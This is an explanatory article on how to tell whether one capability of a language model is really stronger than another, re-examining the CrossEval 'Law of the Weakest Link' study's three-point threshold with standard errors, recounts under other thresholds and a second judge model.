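# When is one AI capability stronger than another? Score-gap thresholds in benchmark comparisons

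## What it takes to compare two capabilities of one model

Developers measure large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks cover several capabilities, meaning kinds of task that are scored separately, such as coding or reasoning. Evaluators often compare one model's scores across capabilities, call it strong at one and weak at another, and then ask how it does on tasks that need both.

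*Law of the Weakest Link* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares capabilities within each of 17 models, using a benchmark called CrossEval. On a scale from 1 to 100, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024) scored 65.47 on coding and 62.88 on reasoning. Does that 2.59-point gap mean the model is better at coding?

The gap (the absolute difference between the two scores) is 2.59 points. Zhong and colleagues called one capability stronger only if the gap exceeded a threshold (Δ) of three points, so they labeled neither of these two Llama 3.1 70B capabilities as stronger. Whether 2.59 points is a large gap depends on how the two scores were produced.

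### From ratings to a score

CrossEval has 100 open-ended prompts for each capability. Most have no single correct answer, so the replies are graded by a judge, a language model that rates other models' answers. For the main results, the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o. It received the prompt, the new answer, and three older answers with ratings and comments from human experts. It then listed the new answer's strengths and point deductions and gave a rating from 1 (terrible) through 3 (middling) to 5 (flawless). Even the two human experts who independently rated each older answer agreed only about 55% of the time.

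Zhong and colleagues averaged the 100 ratings and rescaled the average linearly to 1–100, so one rating step is worth 24.75 points. Converted back to the rating scale, Llama 3.1 70B's averages were 3.605 on coding and 3.50 on reasoning, a total difference of 10.5 rating steps over 100 answers each. If the judge had rated eleven of the reasoning answers one step higher, reasoning would have scored higher than coding.

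### The standard error

If another team had written 100 coding prompts to the same guidelines, the prompts would have been different, and so would the model's average score, at least somewhat. Much of the current practice for handling this variation goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which brought standard tools from other experimental sciences to language-model testing. Miller treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The evaluator wants the model's average score over that population but has only its average over the sample.

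The standard error is the typical distance between the two, that is, between the measured average and the one that unlimited testing would give. For n independently drawn questions it is

SE = s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores on single questions. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval: if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the population average.

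Two kinds of variation contribute to s. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls them data noise and prediction noise. Data noise comes from which questions were sampled, and prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question on different runs. Running each question several times and averaging reduces prediction noise, but only adding more questions reduces data noise.

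An evaluator who cares only about these 100 prompts, and not about a larger population of prompts, has no data noise to worry about. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of that work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. "Better at coding" is a claim about coding in general, so generalized accuracy is nearly always the relevant measure for capabilities, and its uncertainty is larger.

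### Same questions, different questions

A gap between two scores has a standard error of its own. If the scores come from independent sets of questions, it is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²).

If both scores come from the same questions, it is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2·cov),

where cov is the covariance of the two averages. The covariance is positive when the questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, which is the usual case. An equivalent recipe is to subtract the two scores question by question and compute the standard error of those differences. This is a paired comparison, and its advantage is that differences in question difficulty cancel.

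In an invented example, models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and a judge rates each answer from 1 to 5.

| Number of questions | Rating of A | Rating of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A averages 3.6 and B averages 3.4, a gap of 0.2. Each column has a standard deviation of about 1.02, so each average has a standard error of about 0.102. If the two averages are treated as independent, the gap has a standard error of √(0.0105 + 0.0105) = 0.145 and a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.48. That interval includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance in the choice of questions. The paired formula subtracts twice the covariance of the averages, which is 0.0097, and gives a standard error of √(0.0210 − 0.0194) = 0.040. The interval narrows to 0.12 to 0.28, which excludes zero, because most of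 the spread in each column came from some questions being harder than others for both models.

The same numbers could instead be one model's ratings, with 100 coding prompts in the left column and 100 reasoning prompts in the right. The averages are still 3.6 and 3.4, but the two scores in each row are no longer related, because the first coding prompt has no more to do with the first reasoning prompt than with the ninetieth. Reshuffling one column would change the differences between paired scores without changing the averages. Subtracting within rows therefore no longer cancels any shared variation, so the standard error is 0.145 again and the gap is about 1.4 standard errors instead of five.

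Wang explains the difference between the two formulas using school exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, the ten-point gap is more meaningful. Comparing two capabilities of one model is harder than comparing students who took different years' exams, because those exams covered the same subject. Comparing coding with reasoning is more like comparing a chemistry score with a history score.

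Benchmarks that put the same problems into several languages are an exception. For example, CrossEval's prompts for reasoning in Spanish are translations of its English reasoning prompts, so an evaluator with the individual ratings could compare those two scores prompt by prompt. Coding and reasoning prompts have no such matching.

Software now does most of this arithmetic. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that takes a table of scores on single questions and returns the gap, a 95% interval and a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no true difference. The library runs paired tests when both models answered the same questions and unpaired tests when the questions differ. An evaluator comparing two capabilities would normally need the unpaired tests. CrossEval's published results tables give averages without standard errors, so a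 reader who wants an interval around Llama's 2.59 points must first estimate the spread of the ratings.

### What a threshold merges

A rule such as "call one capability stronger if the gap exceeds three points" gives a single yes or no to three questions whose answers can differ: is the gap real, is it large enough to matter, and are the two scores on the same scale?

Here, a gap is real if it would persist under unlimited testing. The size of a gap is not enough to show that it is real. In Miller's illustration with two fictional models, one leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test of 5,000 questions and trails by 3.1 points on a programming test of 164. The paired interval for the mathematics gap runs from a lead of 1.2 points to a lead of 3.8. The interval for the programming gap runs from a deficit of 7.2 points to a lead of 1.0, so that gap may not be real, even though it is larger.

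Real leaderboards show the same dependence on test length. Chandrahas used the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions, to test whether neighbours in the ranking differed significantly. Gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points were not statistically significant, but a gap of 1.5 was. On a test that long, a three-point threshold would discard several differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

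Miller also gives a formula for how many questions an evaluator needs. Under fairly favourable assumptions (no prediction noise, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores), a paired comparison needs about 970 questions to detect a true three-point difference 80% of the time. A comparison of two capabilities is unpaired, so the same formula gives about 1,450 questions in each set.

The more gaps an evaluator checks, the more of them will look real by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions, for a total of 15 pairwise comparisons. Five gaps were significant when tested individually, and three remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Chandrahas's MMLU results include a correction of this kind. The same problem affects a profile of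 one model's strengths and weaknesses, because scores on seven capabilities produce 21 gaps to check.

Whether a real gap is large enough to matter depends on how the model will be used, and statistics can only help to state that question properly. With enough questions, even a gap of a tenth of a point becomes detectable, though hardly anyone would choose a training plan because of it. A gap that fails a significance test may still be large, since a wide confidence interval can include both zero and a big difference. One way to handle this is to decide beforehand which differences are too small to matter, then check whether the data confine the true difference to that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such equivalence tests, with bounds fixed in advance, to look for changes in model behaviour. A threshold of three points could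 serve as a bound, but it would need a justification based on how much three points matter to a user, and the measured gap would still need a confidence interval.

Scale is the hardest of the three questions, and more data does not help answer it. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right in both coding and reasoning. If half of the coding questions and three quarters of the reasoning questions are hard, the model scores 70% on coding and 60% on reasoning. Adding ten thousand questions in the same proportions would make the ten-point gap look more certain, even though it comes entirely from the mix of easy and hard questions.

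Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, describe a benchmark score as the average of s(z) over the mix of difficulties in the benchmark, where s(z) is a model's expected score on a question of difficulty z. They estimated question difficulties for 25 popular benchmarks from the results of many models, and ten of the benchmarks departed from an even spread by at least a tenth of the full difficulty range. They focus on comparing two models on one benchmark, where both models face the same mix. In a comparison of two capabilities, the mix can change along with the subject, and their estimates can't be used to compare difficulty across benchmarks because they rescale it to run from 0 to 1 within each benchmark separately.

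Zhong and colleagues tried to hold difficulty constant by giving every capability in CrossEval 10% easy, 30% medium and 60% hard prompts. But they defined these labels differently for each capability. A hard English prompt makes five or more demands or needs subject expertise. A hard image prompt may require picking out five or more distinct things in a cluttered picture, or professional visual knowledge. These definitions are sensible for writing prompts, but they don't ensure that hard prompts are equally difficult for both capabilities.

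The choice of judge can also shift the scale for one capability relative to the other. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with those of human experts at 0.73 for reasoning and 0.62 for coding. Even a perfect correlation would not rule out such a shift, because adding half a step to every coding rating would leave the correlation unchanged. When Zhong and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge instead, Llama 3.1 70B's reasoning score rose by 1.58 points, to 64.46, and its coding score rose by 6.19, to 71.66. This widened the gap from 2.59 points to 7.20 with no change in the model.

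Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed to make capabilities fully comparable. They suggest calibration studies in which experts from the different domains would give ratings to establish a common scale.

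## CrossEval's three-point rule and the result it gave

Zhong and colleagues released CrossEval in autumn 2024 to find out how a model's score on tasks that need two capabilities relates to its scores on each capability alone. Most of them worked on Meta's Llama team, and they published the study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in April 2025. They tested 17 models from 2024: four from OpenAI, four Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, three models from Reka and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Newer models have superseded all of them, so the scores are now useful mainly as a worked example of how a threshold affects results.

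Several possible answers came from other fields. A strong ability might make up for a weak one, as the psychologist Alfred Adler proposed in 1917. Two abilities might produce more together than either does alone, which theorists call synergy. Or the weakest part might limit the whole. Zhong and colleagues cite the chemist Justus von Liebig's 1840 book on agriculture for this last idea, and they compare a model to a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest stave. They named their finding the "Law of the Weakest Link".

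### Capabilities and combinations

The seven capabilities are English, Spanish, reasoning, coding, image recognition, tool use (such as browsing the web or running code) and long context (working with texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, or word pieces). Zhong and colleagues looked at how often each of the 21 possible pairs came up in public collections of real user requests and kept seven pairs. One of their examples is a question about the trend in Tokyo's rainfall over the past ten years, which requires web browsing to find the figures and reasoning to interpret them.

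| Combination | Typical tasks | Models with all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and reasoning | Explaining algorithms, optimizing code, mathematical calculation | 17 |
| Long context and coding | Debugging a whole code repository, analysing logs | 17 |
| Spanish and reasoning | The reasoning prompts, translated | 17 |
| Image recognition and reasoning | Reading charts and diagrams, visual mathematics | 12 |
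| Spanish and image recognition | The image prompts, translated | 12 |
| Tool use and coding | Running code, analysing uploaded data | 3 |
| Tool use and reasoning | Mathematical and scientific problems | 3 |

That makes 81 pairs. Each pair consists of one model's scores on two capabilities and its cross-capability score, which is its score on tasks that need both. The tool-use rows are short because only the Llama models supported both web browsing and running code. GPT-4o has scores for the two tool-use combinations but not for tool use alone, so the comparison can't be made. None of the combinations include English, so the rule doesn't use English scores.

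Each combination also has its own 100 prompts, with the same mix of difficulties as the single capabilities, for a total of 1,400.

### Human ratings and the choice of judge

The judge's three reference answers for each prompt came mostly from Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 models and ranged from poor to good. The experts gave 8,400 ratings in all and found the work hard. In a pilot on 30% of the prompts, they chose the same rating only 33.65% of the time. Zhong and colleagues revised the guidelines after each of three pilot rounds, and agreement on the full set reached 54.93%.

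They also report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha rose from 0.48 in the first pilot round to 0.76 on the full set. It can be fairly high even though the experts matched exactly only a little more than half the time, because on a graded scale it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a much smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

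To choose a judge, Zhong and colleagues showed each candidate model two of the reference answers with their human ratings and asked it to rate the third. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.697 with the average human rating, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's had 0.696. Without any references, GPT-4o's correlation was only 0.578. Its correlation ranged from 0.498 for English to 0.775 for image recognition with reasoning, depending on the capability or combination. The test was probably easier than the judge's real job, because the reference answers differed in quality by design, and telling a poor answer from a good one is easier than ranking two good ones.

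Zhong and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade every capability, although different judges did best on different capabilities, because Claude tended to give higher ratings than GPT-4o. If Claude had graded the image prompts and GPT-4o the reasoning prompts, some of the gap between the two scores would have come from the difference between the judges.

GPT-4o also graded its own answers and those of other OpenAI models. Because judges tend to favour their own output, Zhong and colleagues write that they leave the GPT results out of the comparative analysis and treat them as a reference point. But the headline count includes nine pairs from OpenAI's models. Zhong and colleagues stated in the first version that Meta's Llama team had no access to the prompts while developing Llama 3.

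### The rule, step by step

One rating step is worth 24.75 points, so a three-point gap is about 0.12 on the rating scale, or one step on about 12 of 100 answers. Across 100 answers, a difference of twelve steps comes to 2.97 points, just under the threshold, and thirteen comes to 3.22, above it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.54 on reasoning and 68.57 on image recognition, a gap of twelve steps, so neither counts as stronger under the rule. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 82.30 on reasoning and 79.09 on coding, a gap of thirteen steps, so reasoning counts as its stronger capability.

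The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Take a model's scores on the two capabilities in a combination and find the gap.
2. If the gap is three points or less, leave the pair out of the count.
3. If it is more than three, label the higher-scoring capability stronger and the lower-scoring one weaker.
4. See where the cross-capability score falls: below both, between them and nearer the weaker, between them and nearer the stronger, or above both.

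Claude 3 Opus is an example of the first outcome. It scored 61.76 on image recognition and 66.22 on reasoning, a gap of 4.46 points, so image recognition is its weaker capability. On prompts that needed both, it scored 53.84, which is 7.92 points below its image recognition score.

Claude 3 Haiku shows the second. It scored 56.81 on reasoning and 67.95 on Spanish, a gap of 11.14 points with a midpoint of 62.38. On reasoning prompts in Spanish it scored 57.80, which is 0.99 points above its reasoning score and 10.15 below its Spanish score.

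Step 2 excludes Llama 3.1 70B because its coding and reasoning scores differ by 2.59 points, less than the three-point threshold. The model scored 67.21 on the combination, higher than on either capability alone. With a two-point threshold, this pair would have counted as a case of the fourth outcome.

### The headline result

Of the 81 pairs, 58 had a gap of more than three points. Zhong and colleagues report that in 38 of these the cross-capability score was below both capabilities, and that in the other 20 it was between them but nearer the weaker. None was nearer the stronger or above both. (A recount from the printed scores gives 37 and 21, which does not affect the argument.)

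The CrossEval paper describes cross-capability performance as matching the weaker capability or falling slightly below it. "Slightly" fits many of the pairs but not all. Among those below both capabilities, the shortfall from the weaker one ranges from 0.13 points, for GPT-4o mini on image prompts in Spanish, to 16.70, for Reka Edge on image recognition with reasoning. In six pairs it is more than ten points. If the weaker capability only capped performance, scores would not fall this far below it, so these large shortfalls need some further explanation.

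The outcomes also differ by combination. In all eleven labeled pairs for long context and coding, the cross-capability score fell below both individual scores, while in all six involving tool use it fell between them. The tool-use pairs have gaps of roughly 12 to 21 points, which leaves a lot of room for a score to land in between. When the gap is just over three points, a small shortfall is enough to put the score below both.

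Zhong and colleagues add that no cross-capability score "ever comes close to or exceeds the stronger individual capability". For the labeled pairs, it is true that none exceeds it, but whether any comes close depends on what counts as close. On coding with reasoning, o1-preview scored 79.58, 2.72 points below its reasoning score. If those had been its scores on two separate capabilities, neither would have counted as stronger under the three-point rule.

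Based on the count and a prompting experiment on two of the models, Zhong and colleagues advised developers to prioritize finding and improving a model's weakest capabilities. That advice depends on the labels identifying capabilities that really are weaker, so the choice of threshold matters outside the paper.

### The case for three points

Zhong and colleagues introduce the threshold to pick out the pairs in which one capability is distinctly stronger. That aim is sensible, because if a model scores 69.31 on reasoning and 69.19 on coding, as Llama 3.1 405B did, there is little point in asking which of the two holds it back. But they don't explain why they chose three points rather than two or five.

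What they offer instead is a check that the pattern survives other choices. They put every labeled pair on a common scale, with the weaker capability at −1, the stronger at +1 and the average of the two at 0. If w, s and c are the weaker, stronger and cross-capability scores, the position on that scale is

2(c − w)/(s − w) − 1.

Claude 3 Haiku's Spanish reasoning is at −0.82, just above its weaker capability, and Claude 3 Opus's image reasoning is at −4.55, far below its weaker capability. With GPT-4o as judge, a density plot of these positions peaks slightly below −1. Zhong and colleagues redrew the plot for each whole-number threshold from 1 to 6 points, and did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge. They report that the scores cluster around the weaker capability in every version.

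This is decent evidence that the pattern does not depend on the three-point threshold. However, any pair with a gap of more than six points appears in all six plots, so the plots are not independent tests.

The cluster also looks tighter as the threshold rises. With GPT-4o as judge, the density axis goes up to 0.14 for a threshold of one point and to 0.40 for a threshold of six. This is partly because the formula divides by the gap. A cross-capability score two points below the weaker capability lands at −3 when the gap is two points and at −1.4 when the gap is ten. Raising the threshold removes the pairs with small gaps, whose scores the formula spreads out most. But dividing by the gap doesn't explain why the peak is near −1. If cross-capability scores had followed the stronger capability, the same formula would have gathered them around +1.

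The plots also don't show how many pairs each threshold includes, or how many of those fall into each of the four outcomes. So readers can see that the general shape persists, but not what the 38 and the 20 would have become under another rule.

Zhong and colleagues also do not address sampling error. They report scores without standard errors and did not derive the threshold from the spread of the ratings. They used 100 prompts per set to represent the capabilities equally and to limit the cost of expert ratings. Their appendix on limitations discusses the choice of Spanish, the small role of images, the relationships between capabilities and whether scores on different capabilities are comparable, but not whether a fresh set of 100 prompts would produce the same labels.

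### Later work

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have adopted the three-point rule or tested it on new data. Some cite the study, including *EvalTree* (2025), which presents a method for finding a model's weaknesses, and *CDT* (2025), which presents a framework for classifying capabilities. Researchers who have since studied how capabilities combine have mostly used measures that don't require deciding which capability is stronger.

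One such measure is the product of the separate scores. If a model solves 80% of the tasks that need one capability and 70% of those that need another, and success on one is independent of success on the other, it should solve 56% of the tasks that need both. That is lower than either score, so on pass/fail tests a combined score below both separate scores may simply match their product. The calculation does not directly apply to CrossEval's scores, because they are average ratings.

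*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) turns this into a ratio, the accuracy on the combined problem divided by the product of the separate accuracies. A ratio of 1 means the combined accuracy equals that product. The paper also proves that the ratio drops when a model gets several independent attempts and only needs to succeed once. Suppose a model solves each of two subproblems 1% of the time. In ten attempts, it has about a 9.6% chance of solving a given subproblem at least once, and the product of the two chances is about 0.9%. But solving the combined problem requires getting both parts right in the same attempt, and the chance of that happening at least once in ten is only about 0.1%. For very hard problems, the ratio approaches one divided by the number of attempts, so the way a benchmark counts attempts can by itself produce a large shortfall.

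In *UNO-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) also used the product, for models that handle images, video and audio. They wrote 1,250 questions that combine these inputs and checked them by removing one input at a time. A question failed if it could still be answered with an input missing. By their count, 98% passed. They found that weak models were held back on the combined questions, as the weakest-link idea would suggest, but in strong models the abilities reinforced each other. CrossEval has no labeled pair in which the abilities reinforce each other.

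*Compose and Fuse* (2025) reports a result between those two. One of its experiments compares models given all the facts as text with models given the facts spread across text, images and audio. Average accuracy was 94.45% with text alone and 70.29% with the facts spread out, which was still higher than with images alone or audio alone. However, only one fact mattered for the answer and the rest were distractors, so these tasks did not require several capabilities in the way CrossEval's combinations do.

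Another approach keeps the questions the same. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) describes a test of 300 long tasks, each with two to ten steps that call for different skills. Models answered the steps separately and then as parts of the full task. Accuracy was consistently lower in the full task, especially for less capable models. Because the steps are the same in both conditions, the comparison does not depend on two different sets of prompts being equally hard.

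Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) also use the name in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, but their "Weakest Link Effect" concerns where information sits in a prompt. They gave models 18 documents, two of which contained the facts needed for the answer, and varied the positions of those two. Ministral 8B answered 29.71% of the questions correctly when both documents were in the first third of the prompt and 18.67% when both were in the middle third. With one in each, it answered 21.54% correctly, which is below the average of those two scores, 24.19%.

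Zhang and colleagues set no minimum gap. They plot 95% confidence intervals and compare the split condition with the plain average of the other two, using 1,246 questions on this dataset. The idea of a weakest link hardly applies when two positions are about equally good. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, scored 28.15% with both documents in the middle, 27.61% with both at the end and 27.66% with one in each.

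## The CrossEval results under other thresholds and a second judge

Zhong and colleagues published all the scores behind their count, so anyone can repeat it with a different threshold. With GPT-4o as the judge, whole-number thresholds from zero to six give these results:

| Threshold (Δ) | Labeled pairs | Below both capabilities | Between, nearer the weaker | Nearer the stronger or above it | Share below both |
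|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 51 | 25 | 5 | 63% |
| 1 | 74 | 45 | 25 | 4 | 61% |
| 2 | 64 | 39 | 23 | 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 58 | 37 | 21 | 0 | 64% |
| 4 | 47 | 27 | 20 | 0 | 57% |
| 5 | 40 | 22 | 18 | 0 | 55% |
| 6 | 28 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 50% |

A threshold of zero labels all 81 pairs, because no model got identical scores on the two capabilities in a combination. The row for three points differs from the published 38 and 20 by one pair. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even the in-between pair closest to the boundary, out of 21, is 0.25 points from it, or one rating step on one answer. In that pair, GPT-4o mini scored 0.25 points higher on reasoning in Spanish than on reasoning. With the published figures, the share of pairs below both capabilities would be 66% instead of 64%.

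Cross-capability scores are mostly closer to the weaker capability than to the stronger one, or below both, and this barely depends on the threshold. It is true of 76 of the 81 scores (94%) with no threshold, 62 of 64 with a threshold of two points, and every remaining score with a threshold of three points or more.

The share of pairs that fall below both capabilities is less stable. It stays at about 60 to 64% up to a threshold of three, then drops to exactly half at six. At a threshold of ten, only 14 pairs remain, and ten of them fall between the two capabilities.

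Much of this decline comes from the six tool-use pairs, which all fall in between and have gaps large enough to appear in every row of the table. They make up 10% of the labeled pairs at a threshold of three and 21% at a threshold of six. Without them, the share below both would fall only from 71% to 64%. The number of long-context and coding pairs, which all fall below both, also drops from 11 to four. A higher threshold therefore changes which models and combinations the evidence comes from, as well as making the test stricter.

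The published density plots contain no counts, so they don't show any of this. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, does give counts at several thresholds. It sorts 354 families of problems by the help a model needed: none, a roadmap, the answers to intermediate steps, or more than that. The threshold is the number of attempts that must succeed, and the paper gives the size of each group for thresholds from one to five. As the threshold rises, the group that needed no help shrinks from 96 families to 26, and the unsolved group grows from 189 to 286. The paper states that the order of the groups by size is the same at every threshold, which is very nearly right, but the two middle groups tie at 21 when the threshold is five.

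### The five exceptions

Three is the smallest whole-number threshold at which CrossEval has no exceptions. More exactly, any threshold of 2.59 or above removes them all. The five exceptions all come from one combination, coding and reasoning:

| Model | Reasoning | Coding | Gap | Coding and reasoning together | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.84 | 72.03 | 0.81 | 73.33 | Above both |
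| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.97 | 55.08 | 1.11 | 55.08 | Equal to the stronger |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.31 | 71.17 | 1.86 | 72.03 | Above both |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.25 | 65.60 | 2.35 | 64.73 | Nearer the stronger |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.88 | 65.47 | 2.59 | 67.21 | Above both |

None of this shows how Zhong and colleagues chose a threshold of three points. Their plots for thresholds of one and two include exceptions, and their main table prints all five. But the choice affects how the finding reads. They could write that the finding held in all cases with a threshold of three, but with a threshold of two they would have reported a strong tendency with two exceptions in 64 pairs.

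Most of the exceptions are slight. GPT-4o's combined score is 0.49 points above its reasoning score, a difference of two rating steps over 100 answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash is on the stronger side of the midpoint by about one step. Llama 3.1 70B is the clearest case, at 1.74 points above its coding score, or seven steps. Two of the five exceptions are OpenAI models graded by an OpenAI model. Without the four OpenAI models, 65 pairs remain at a threshold of zero. The combined score is below both individual scores in 44 of them and nearer the weaker score in 18, and the other three are exceptions. At a threshold of three, 49 pairs remain, with the combined score below both in 33 and nearer the weaker in 16.

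The three-point rule drops 23 pairs, including five exceptions. All five are among the nine pairs for coding and reasoning. The other 14 pairs are spread over three combinations and include no exceptions. If small gaps alone produced exceptions, some should appear in those combinations too, so the five are harder to dismiss than their small gaps would suggest.

The rule also drops some of the largest shortfalls in the data. Reka Core scored 60.90 on long context and 62.38 on coding, but only 41.25 on tasks that needed both. That is 19.65 points below the lower of the two scores, the largest shortfall in any of the 81 pairs, but it isn't in the headline count because the long-context and coding scores are only 1.48 points apart. Five other models have long-context and coding scores within three points of each other, and they scored between 5.51 and 18.19 points below the lower of the two on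 tasks that needed both.

Neither capability is clearly weaker in these six pairs, so leaving them out is reasonable if the question is whether the weaker capability determines the combined score. But the pairs show that a model can do far worse on a combination than on either capability alone, even when the two capabilities have similar scores.

### Using three points for every comparison

Zhong and colleagues apply the threshold when they compare the scores of the two individual capabilities, but not when they compare either one with the cross-capability score. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 76.74 on long context, 80.70 on coding and 76.12 on the combination. The cross-capability score counts as below both individual scores, though it is only 0.62 points below the long-context score. Two individual capabilities whose scores differed by 0.62 points would have counted as equal.

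A consistent rule would use three points throughout. It would call the cross-capability score clearly below the weaker capability if it is more than three points lower, clearly above if it is more than three points higher, and level otherwise. For the 58 labeled pairs, that gives:

| Combination | Clearly below the weaker | Level with the weaker | Clearly above the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and reasoning | 0 | 8 | 0 |
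| Image recognition and reasoning | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Long context and coding | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Spanish and reasoning | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| Spanish and image recognition | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Tool use and coding | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tool use and reasoning | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 19 | 34 | 5 |

When scores within three points of each other count as equal, the most common result is a score equal to the weaker capability's, and scores below both capabilities are no longer the majority. Of the 37 pairs previously counted as below both, 18 are within three points of the weaker capability, as are 16 of the 21 pairs previously counted as between the two.

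This supports the weakest-link idea in one respect. If the weaker capability set the limit, the combined score should be close to that capability's score, and it is in 34 of 58 pairs. The weaker capability alone doesn't explain the 19 scores that are clearly lower, 14 of which come from two combinations: long context with coding, and image recognition with reasoning. Of the five scores clearly above the weaker capability, four are Llama models' scores on tool use. The fifth is Claude 3 Sonnet's score of 60.52 on image prompts in Spanish, which is 3.96 points above its image recognition score.

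Under the same rule, the cross-capability score is more than three points below the stronger capability's score in 57 of the 58 pairs. The exception is o1-preview on coding and reasoning. This finding is firmer than the published split between 38 and 20 because it doesn't depend on differences of a fraction of a point.

Of the five exceptions, only Llama 3.1 70B has a combined score more than three points above its weaker capability (4.33 points). Under the consistent rule, the other four combined scores are level with the scores for both capabilities, so they are poor evidence for or against a weakest link.

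"Level" here means only that the measured distance is three points or less. With 100 prompts per score, the true distance could be larger.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge

Zhong and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, to guard against the biases of a single one. A recount of those scores gives:

| Threshold (Δ) | Labeled pairs | Below both capabilities | Between, nearer the weaker | Nearer the stronger or above it | Share below both |
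|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 44 | 22 | 15 | 54% |
| 1 | 69 | 36 | 21 | 12 | 52% |
| 2 | 58 | 29 | 20 | 9 | 50% |
| 3 | 48 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 50% |
| 4 | 42 | 20 | 16 | 6 | 48% |
| 5 | 36 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 42% |
| 6 | 32 | 13 | 13 | 6 | 41% |

The row for three points matches the published counts of 24, 18 and 6. (The paper's text mentions five models nearer the stronger capability, while the caption of its results table says six. The closest call is Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of a point past the midpoint.)

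Scores still tend to fall on the weaker side under the second judge, but with more exceptions. At a threshold of three, 42 of 48 scores (88%) are on the weaker side, compared with all 58 under GPT-4o. The peak of the density plot also moves from slightly below the weaker capability to slightly above it. Zhong and colleagues call the law "evaluator-agnostic" because both peaks are close to the weaker capability.

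With this judge, six exceptions remain at a threshold of three points. Their gaps range from 7.07 to 11.76, so all six would also remain at a threshold of seven. A threshold of 12 would remove them but leave only eight of the 81 pairs.

The paper also reports that no cross-capability score exceeds the score for the stronger capability when Claude is the judge. That holds for the 48 labeled pairs, though by only 0.01 in one case, where Llama 3.1 70B scored 71.65 on coding with reasoning and 71.66 on coding alone. Among the 33 unlabeled pairs, seven cross-capability scores exceed the scores for both individual capabilities. Three of those seven are grades Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its own answers.

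With a three-point threshold for every comparison, 14 of the 48 cross-capability scores are clearly below the weaker capability, 22 are level with it and 12 are clearly above it. Six are within three points of the stronger capability, whereas only one was when GPT-4o was the judge. So the claim that cross-capability scores are far from the stronger capability depends more on the judge than does the claim that they tend toward the weaker one.

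### Why coding and reasoning differ

With Claude as the judge, all six exceptions are again in coding and reasoning. Zhong and colleagues suggest that training may explain this, because coding and reasoning are central to current model development and the training data may include many tasks that need both. Practice on such tasks would raise the combined score. They add that the pattern doesn't appear when GPT-4o is the judge.

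With a three-point threshold, it doesn't. But four of the six models are also among the five exceptions that the threshold removes under GPT-4o:

| Model | Gap with GPT-4o as judge | Gap with Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.35 | 7.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.86 | 7.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.11 | 11.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.59 | 7.20 |

The combined score for these four was on the stronger side with both judges, but the gap grew from too small for a label to more than twice the threshold. The other two exceptions under Claude are Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, so a Claude model was grading answers from its own family.

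The same combination stands out under both judges, which gives the training explanation some support. But training doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B and 70B are exceptions while 405B, the largest model in the family, is not. It also can't explain why the gaps grew, since the models' training was the same whichever judge graded them.

The average scores of the 17 models suggest another contribution:

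| Tasks | Average with GPT-4o as judge | Average with Claude as judge | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 66.62 | 68.89 | 2.27 |
| Coding | 66.37 | 72.66 | 6.29 |
| Coding and reasoning together | 65.35 | 71.54 | 6.19 |

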